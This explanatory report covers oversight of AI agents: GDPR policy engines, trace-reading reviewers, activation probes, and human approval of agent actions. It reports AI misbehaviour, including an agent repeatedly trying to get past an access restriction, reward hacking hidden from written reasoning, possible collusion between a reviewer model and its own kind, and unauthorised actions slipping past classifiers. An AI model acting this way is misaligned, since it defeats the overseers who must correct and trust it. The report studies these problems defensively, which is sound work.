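Kahani and colleagues apply rules over traces to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Their monitor converts each step of an agent's work into one of six kinds of event: a user message, an agent message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or a request for erasure. It labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or date of birth, and with the purposes it serves. Four rules then apply:

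- **Consent.** If a purpose requires consent, a consent event for that purpose must appear earlier in the trace.
- **Purpose limitation.** Every purpose attached to an event must be on a list that the organisation has declared.
- **Data minimisation.** A tool call may contain only the categories of data that its purpose needs.
- **Erasure.** After an erasure event for a person, no later event may disclose that person's identity.

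Suppose a new customer tells the bank's account-opening agent that she agreed to marketing yesterday and wants to join the mailing list. The agent requests to send her a marketing email. The monitor searches the trace for a consent event, which only the bank's opt-in system can create. It finds none, so it blocks the email and logs the reason. For some violations, the monitor can correct the action instead of blocking it, such as by removing an unnecessary date of birth from a database query.

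The researchers tested the monitor on four agents. They adapted the online shop, airline and hospital agents from published examples and wrote the bank's account-opening agent themselves. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers set them up to do whatever the user asked, so that any protection came from the monitor. They tested each agent on 400 conversations designed to cause a violation and 100 harmless ones. Without a monitor, the shop and bank agents broke the consent rule every time.

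With perfectly accurate labels, the monitor blocked every violation and raised no false alarms. This confirms that the rules work as written, but Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not predict how the monitor would perform in a real company. They also tried Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data. It wrongly blocked at most 2% of harmless conversations but let through nearly all the consent violations because it keeps no record of earlier events.

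Checking the rules added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible, but that excludes the time spent labelling the data. In Wu and Gong's engine, identifying what data a message referred to took 90 of the 106 milliseconds needed per action.

Kahani and colleagues also wrote the four rules in Rego, a policy language, and an auditor can run this version on a stored trace with free software. It gave the same verdict as the live monitor on all 720 traces the researchers compared. An auditor could therefore recheck the bank's decisions without trusting the program that made them.

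### Wrong labels and vague terms

The labels are the weakest part of this method. Randomly removing 10% of the data labels caused the monitor to miss up to 12% of violations, depending on the rule and the agent. Adding wrong labels at the same rate caused it to block up to 16% of harmless conversations. With half the labels missing, it failed to stop 60% of the bank agent's erasure violations.

Errors in real data can be less random. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a faulty setting dropped the accent marks when Vietnamese names were converted. A rule against opening accounts for people on the list would not have helped, because the program applying it would have received the wrong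 names.

Vague legal terms pose a different problem. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose. Kahani and colleagues turn this into a fixed list of categories for each purpose, but someone still has to decide what belongs on the list. To test their own readings of the law, the researchers gave a model the text of the GDPR articles and had it judge a sample of violations independently. Its judgements matched theirs in 99% of the data minimisation cases but only 71% of the consent cases. Much of the disagreement was about when consent is required to use a customer-support channel for another purpose.

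Their basic erasure rule also omits the law's exceptions, such as the one for records a firm must keep by law. A bank would have to add these, because it cannot delete its identity-check records on request. The bank's lawyers choose how to interpret the law, and a policy engine applies their interpretation, including any errors, to every case.

Some firms may use a language model to translate their written policies into rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation can omit or invent a condition. They recommend checking that every written requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Neither check helps with a requirement that depends on meaning. More than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien violated requirements of this kind, for example by putting false statements into a report the agent had permission to write. A model-based reviewer might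 detect some of these attacks.

### Wrongly blocked work

A detection rate means little unless we also know how much work is lost, because blocking every action would prevent every violation. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on the same 97 office tasks, using an agent that was repeatedly reminded of the user's request. The first policy traces where each detail of an action came from. The stricter second policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the conversation.

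| Setting | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Policy that traces details | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Stricter policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The stricter policy reduced the share of work completed by another 29 percentage points and stopped hardly any more attacks. A bank that looked only at the last column might still choose it.

Rules can also help an agent finish its task. In simulated airline customer service, the engine built by Palumbo and colleagues raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, explain how this can happen. The airline's booking tools accept any correctly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable ticket without getting an error, and it can't then recover the task. If a rule blocks the cancellation,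 the agent can still handle the request correctly. Four such rules raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, extra rules brought no gain.

Almost all of the airline improvement came from the rule about cancellations, which made 161 blocks, all of them correct. A rule about baggage made 42 blocks, and 40 were wrong. The same people wrote both rules as short programs of the same kind, so a bank cannot assume that a rule works because similar ones do.

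An agent can recover from a wrong block if it has another way to do the job. On long tasks, Sapien's agents got past 84% of blocks within one more attempt. On short tasks, an allowed action followed only 31% of blocks, because the blocked step was usually the one the user had asked for. In one wrong block, the policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Writing policies also adds delay. Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to write one for each long task, although checking an action against a fixed rule took less than a millisecond.

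All these results come from simulated tasks, and each team tested an engine or a set of rules that it had built. A bank needs figures from its own work, and Kaptein and colleagues suggest a way to get them. The engine first runs each new policy without enforcing it and records which actions the policy would have blocked. Staff compare that list with what the agents were supposed to do, and turn the policy on once its false-alarm rate is acceptable. A trial like this could have exposed the problem with the baggage rule before it blocked any customer's request.

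## How well can automated reviewers find problems that no rule describes?

Suppose the bank's agent writes in a report that a borrower has caught up on its payments when it has not. The agent has permission to read the records, write the report and send it to the regional manager, so the policy engine allows every step. Nobody can list in advance every false statement an agent might make, so catching this one requires a check that doesn't depend on a specific rule.

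Organisations use statistical checks for unusual activity, language models that read traces, and probes, which are small classifiers that work on the numbers inside the agent's model. Each produces a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. That choice affects how many problems go undetected and how many hours analysts spend on false alarms.

### Statistical checks

A statistical check compares current activity with past activity. Suppose that over three months the reporting agent opened an average of 220 records per report, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 40. Today it opens 460. That is (460 − 220) ÷ 40 = 6 standard deviations above the average, and the system raises an alert. The same calculation works for emails per hour or the share of requests that the policy engine blocks. It takes very little computation and needs only fields that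 the bank already records.

Unusual activity is often harmless. The agent may have a good reason to open 460 records at the end of a quarter. These checks would also miss the report with the false statement, because its counts would be normal. A normal range is hard to define because agents often take different steps when they repeat a task, and the bank needs a new baseline whenever it changes the agent's model or instructions. These checks are best at finding faults that affect volume, such as an agent stuck in a loop.

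### Language models that read traces

A language model can judge the content of a trace. The organisation gives it the trace and a description of what counts as a problem, and asks it to assign any problem a category and a severity. If the loan records and the report are both in the trace, the model could compare them and detect the false statement.

Automated reviewers can also judge the combined effect of a series of steps. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents, and had rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole traces. It wants reviewers to check whether each action is allowed and also to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

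The description of what to look for can be quite general. OpenAI has had reasoning models search real conversations for failures that nobody had listed beforehand, using the users' reactions as clues. For example, a user who keeps rephrasing the same request may not be getting what they need. This method would help less with an agent that works overnight, when no user is there to react.

Some reviewers of this kind judge an action before it takes effect, as the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does.

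### Why most alerts can be false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the bank's agents carry out a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It flags 80 of the harmful actions, but it also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Only 1.6% of its alerts are real. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

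*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At ten minutes per alert, analysts would need about 850 hours to review them all. The bank therefore adds a second reviewer, which keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 95% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alerts and about 250 false ones, which take about 54 hours to review, but the bank now misses 28 harmful actions instead of 20.

The result depends heavily on how common harm is:

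| Harmful actions per million | True and false alerts from the first reviewer | True and false alerts after the second | Share of remaining alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 and 5,000 | 7 and 250 | 3% |
| 100 | 80 and 5,000 | 72 and 250 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 800 and 5,000 | 720 and 250 | 74% |

A real bank doesn't know which row of the table it is in. The example also assumes that the second reviewer's rates stay the same for actions the first has flagged. The harmless actions among these are the most suspicious-looking, so a reviewer that removes 95% of false alerts in ordinary traffic would probably remove a smaller share here. If both reviewers run on the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes.

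Another assumption is that each action counts separately, but analysts usually investigate whole tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how quickly false alarms build up within a task. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At the bank's rate of 0.5%, a harmless task with 100 tool calls has a 39% chance. The true figure is lower if errors tend to fall in the same tasks.

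### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on monitoring agents in daily use. Its staff use coding agents that can reach some internal systems, including the code behind certain safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises OpenAI's March 2026 account of this monitoring. The automated reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the full conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's written reasoning. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigned a category and a severity and sent suspicious cases to human investigators.

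OpenAI said its automated reviewer covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The reviewer read tens of millions of traces in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff had deliberately provoked the agents as a test. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

If the total was 20 million traces, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 0.5% of traces would have raised about 100,000 false alerts, so OpenAI's reviewer must either be far more precise than that or have a strict threshold for a moderate alert. A strict threshold keeps the workload manageable but misses more problems.

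OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many problems the reviewer missed in real use. The reviewer did flag every case that employees had reported independently, but employees report only what they notice. It also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check of how much agent activity the monitoring system covered. The gap in coverage could matter more than its size suggests, because 0.1% of 20 million traces is 20,000, and the unmonitored traces came mainly from custom or local setups, where agents may behave differently.

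In at least one case, the monitoring changed how agents behaved. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and repeatedly tried to get past the restriction before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had encouraged these attempts and reworded them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

By October 2026 the system had more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in this order:

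0. Activation probes
1. A model-based reviewer
2. An investigative agent
3. An automated investigation

Layered monitoring can use cheap checks to cover a large volume of activity and reserve slower, more expensive work for the cases they flag. A human response comes last. But if each layer receives only the cases that the previous one passed on, nobody looks at a problem that the cheapest check missed.

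OpenAI also audits current internal traffic. One way to audit traffic is to read a random sample of the traces that no layer flagged. This can reveal common problems that the reviewers overlook, but it is much less useful for rare ones. In the bank's example, 28 harmful actions remain among about a million that never reach an analyst. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and the bank would need to check about 107,000 to have a 95% chance.

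### Can a model review its own kind?

OpenAI makes both the reviewer and the agents it watches, so if a model started to scheme, another copy of it might decide not to report it. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that this is a concern and that the company needs to measure it. He thought it made sense for now to rely mainly on the most powerful models. Several reviewers, including older models, read every trace. Most of the misbehaviour so far has come from agents that are too eager to complete a task or to appear to have done so.

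Using several models is the stronger part of this reply. The observation about eager agents rests partly on what the reviewers reported, so it cannot rule out behaviour that the reviewers would overlook or conceal. Older models add some variety, but they may share weaknesses that come from OpenAI's training methods. The bank could use a reviewer from a different supplier, but it would have to send its customers' data to another company.

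### What written reasoning can leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer can look there for signs of intent. For example, an agent might write that it will report a payment as received because this is the quickest way to finish. But the written reasoning can also leave such intentions out. Some of the best evidence for this comes from research on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as by copying the answers to a test.

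*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained with a faulty scoring method. These models exploited the fault in at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of two other kinds of task, compared with an average of 5% for normally trained models. A reviewer that read their reasoning usually missed this. The researchers scored reviewers by multiplying the share of hacks caught by the share of honest runs correctly left alone, so a coin toss would score 0.25. The best result was 0.34. A more capable reviewer is of limited help when the reasoning never mentions the problem. Replacing the small model GPT-4.1-mini with the much newer GPT-5.6-luna raised the score by only 0.09 to 0.12 on average.

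Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) warns that newer models appear better able to shape what they write in their reasoning. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looks for signs of cheating inside the model rather than in its written reasoning.

### How probes work

As a language model processes text, it calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and applies a standard function to the total:

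score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the *x* values are activations, the *w* values are weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −2. The total is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 2 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. Real models have thousands of activations per token. To find the weights, developers run labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model and adjust the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

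Goodfire built its probes by comparing average activations across simple coding examples. It reports that the probes caught cases of reward hacking that reviewers of written reasoning missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data.

It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, across three leading open models and three benchmarks. In some of those runs, a model copied a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem itself. Such high rates make alerts look more reliable than they would be at a bank. If half of all runs involve cheating, the reviewer from the earlier example would be right in 99% of its alerts, compared with 1.6% when one action in 10,000 is harmful.

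### Results from probes built for live services

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several probe designs against language models that read the same requests. The probe they chose averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage can still be detected in a very long prompt.

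| Share of requests | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long harmful requests missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Deliberately disguised harmful requests missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

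The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Kramár and colleagues also tried combining the two, using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI, which develops the model Beam, tested a probe on full agent traces. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score also reflects earlier messages. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. The researchers had set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate dataset, and the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless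 traces in the test data.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained specifically for this task, while Kimi K3 had only general instructions and one attempt per passage. The labels also came from a language model, so the detection rates measure agreement with that model. In a test with single requests, the text reviewers did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

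The false alarm rate also depended on the kind of work. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%, while Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions, flagged 0.03%. An organisation with 10,000 harmless tasks a day could get 56 false alerts from this probe if its work looked like those sessions, or about 540 if it looked like the main test data.

Both teams studied people who misuse a model. Their results do not show that a probe would detect an agent that misleads its own user. Alfano and colleagues also leave open whether their probe would work on a model trying to evade it.

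### How much the inside of a model adds

Probes would be especially valuable if activations revealed things that the text does not. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this by training monitors to tell whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors received activations from the original run, while others received only activations from the same model rereading a paraphrased or reformatted copy of the text.

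The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Access to the original run improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014. It helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour.

This suggests that, for these two behaviours, a monitor could recover most of the useful information by running the text through the model again. The result does not contradict Goodfire's finding, since reward hacking is a different behaviour and a reviewer can miss things that are visible in the text. But it makes the low cost of probes a more dependable reason to use them than any special insight they might give into a model's intentions.

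### Cost, delay and access

Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a second model of similar ability could double the computing needed. One solution is to start with a check that needs less computing. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a weaker classifier screens each exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. A false alarm at this stage only adds some computing, so the weaker classifier can flag more exchanges. This reduced computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 with similar resistance to attack.

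Probes take little compute, but they still need some hardware. With 64 people using Beam at once, running the probe on the model's four processors reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor of its own cut the loss to 0.6%.

The delay also depends on how the probe runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes free software that can run a probe as part of generation, where it can stop the model before the next token, or alongside generation, where it adds no delay to the response. If the review had come after 30 minutes, like OpenAI's, the bank might still have had time to ask the consultancy to delete the email unread.

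A bank may not have all these options. Companies that rent a closed model normally cannot see its activations, and some suppliers show only a summary of its written reasoning. The bank would depend on the supplier's probes, and a probe trained on cyberattacks is unlikely to detect a false statement about a borrower. To use its own probes, the bank would have to run an open model. Otherwise it can rely on statistical checks and on language models that read the agent's traces.

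### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

A high AUROC does not guarantee useful alerts, because it summarises performance across all thresholds and an organisation uses only one. Gao tested whether probes could predict that an agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's result. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, produced false alarms in 19% and 20%. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and considers the test too small to be conclusive.

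Setting a threshold can also take hundreds of examples of harmless tasks. To be 95% confident that false alarms stay within a share *α* of harmless tasks, an organisation needs at least log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *α*) independent examples, which is 59 for a limit of 5% and 598 for a limit of 0.5%. These are the minimums for choosing a threshold, and they don't measure how many harmful tasks the monitor would then detect.

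A threshold can stop working when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and retested them after updating the models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 2% of tests when a model was compressed by storing its numbers less precisely, but in 43 to 54% of tests after further training, depending on the method. Probes for personal data were the most fragile. An adjustment that needed little computation and no new labelled examples repaired all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried it.

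Text reviewers can have a similar problem, since a new model may write its reasoning differently. The bank should retest its reviewers after every update, including those a supplier doesn't announce. It can spot some unannounced updates by checking the field in its traces that records which model answered.

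## Does human approval of agent actions protect anyone?

Policy engines and automated reviewers make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to ask a person. The bank's mail system holds each outside email until a supervisor releases it, and many coding agents ask their user before they run a command. Approval protects customers only if the person notices the dangerous request among the harmless ones and refuses it.

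### The case for asking a person

A person may know things that no record contains. The supervisor might have heard at a meeting that the bank ended its contract with a consultancy last week, while the policy engine still lists it as an approved recipient.

People can also judge whether an action fits the task without needing a rule for each mismatch. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners answered questions about how they handle agents' permission requests. About 64% said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 67% said they are less likely to grant a request that does not match the task.

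A supervisor who approves an agent's email can explain the decision and answer for it, which is one reason some laws require human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents' mistakes can be irreversible, so someone has to assess actions while the agent works. But they argue that today's agents give that person very little help.

People can judge an agent's actions fairly well in a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

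### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve its actions by default. In August 2026 Anthropic switched new sessions on most of its plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compared the two.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

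The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only slightly more than the classifier alone. The gain would have been small because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

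Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

### Approval fatigue in daily work

Approval fatigue means people who face many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

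The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts a task. Some of those rejections must be about preference rather than danger, so the figure doesn't measure the share of bad plans that people catch. But users evidently read the plans and have opinions about them.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have ever turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of those reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains.

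Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because the heaviest users also hear about the most problems, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

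In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reports, and actual oversight may be weaker, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews and observation of everyday AI use that people often let their oversight lapse without realising it.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

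Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design as it stood in March 2026. Each action falls into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them later in the project's version history.
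3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first one flagged before it decides. Both apply more than twenty rules, including rules against mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside.

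The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks some facts. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job", the classifier cannot determine whether the job number in the agent's command came from a search or was made up.

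Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

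The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

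### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on cases where consent is hardest to judge. They wrote 128 requests that were often vague about which items the agent could touch, such as a request to cancel an old job when several jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the request authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those (81%) through.

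Of the 115 misses, 51 came from a gap in coverage. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items. Such edits belong to the second tier, so the classifier did not check them.

Coverage explains only a small part of the difference between 81% and 17%, because the classifier also missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions it did check. The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the command often looked routine and only the target was wrong. To detect this, the classifier would have needed information about who owned each item, which the design largely prevents it from having. The classifier also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it checked.

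The test used four invented types of task, one model and one run per request. A language model judged the actions, and its judgements matched a person's in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Ji and colleagues say their result and Anthropic's are not directly comparable, because the 17% covers accidental mistakes in ordinary work. The 81% is also not evidence in favour of human approval, because no people reviewed the same actions.

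Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly by giving it information on whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The strengthened classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12%.

### How much the comparison with people shows

Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so reviewers only had to pay attention to catch them. The testers had no project of their own to protect and no special knowledge of what a project's owner would want. The experiment was therefore a much better test of people's attention than of their contextual judgement, which is the best reason to ask for their approval.

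Anthropic was also testing its own product while making it the default. The company gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not work, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation.

Data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

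Other experiments have found higher catch rates for people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. Some saw only an ordinary prompt, while others also saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the agent's steps.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful or unauthorised | Share of these that people blocked |
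|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, plain-language prompt | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with history and effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but people did worst when bad requests were rare and the session was long. Those conditions are the closest to real work. The bank's supervisor might release hundreds of harmless emails before a dangerous one arrives.

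These rates change the bank's earlier calculation. Escalating the email to the outside auditor had an expected value of $121 when the bank assumed that a supervisor stops nine leaks out of ten. If the supervisor stops only 13.6% of leaks, the value falls to −$253, and blocking the email would be better. Escalation beats blocking only if the supervisor stops at least 65% of leaks, even if every legitimate email gets through.

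### Automation bias

Approval fatigue comes from repetition, but automation bias comes from trust and can affect someone's first decision of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people make when they rely on automated systems. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. The supervisor might release an email because the agent's summary wrongly lists the recipient as an approved consultant. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a false statement about a borrower in a report that passed every automated check. Adding an automated reviewer could therefore make the supervisor less likely to look for problems that the reviewer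 misses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, while all four studies without the bias had experts doing work like their own. The 13.6% figure therefore may not apply directly to an experienced loan supervisor. However, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems were more likely than other developers to report approving actions without close review, for most types of action.

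People also lose expertise when they stop practising. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As a system handles more of the work, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need for the rare cases it cannot handle. A supervisor who no longer writes lending reports will gradually get worse at spotting a wrong one.

### Reviews that can change the outcome

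A simple improvement is for agents to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. The supervisor could approve the whole reporting task once, including its data sources and recipients, instead of each query and email. Some agents already ask for approval of a plan. But an agent may not follow the approved plan, so a policy engine has to stop any action outside the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that current methods of reducing interruptions either let an agent do more unchecked or depend on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage.

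Cutting the number of prompts alone is not enough. Yan let another 35 people set standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and, when asked, blocked only about 40% of the overreach. When the bank writes its own rules, it should set clear cases to "allow" or "never" in advance and use "ask" only where a supervisor's judgment can help.

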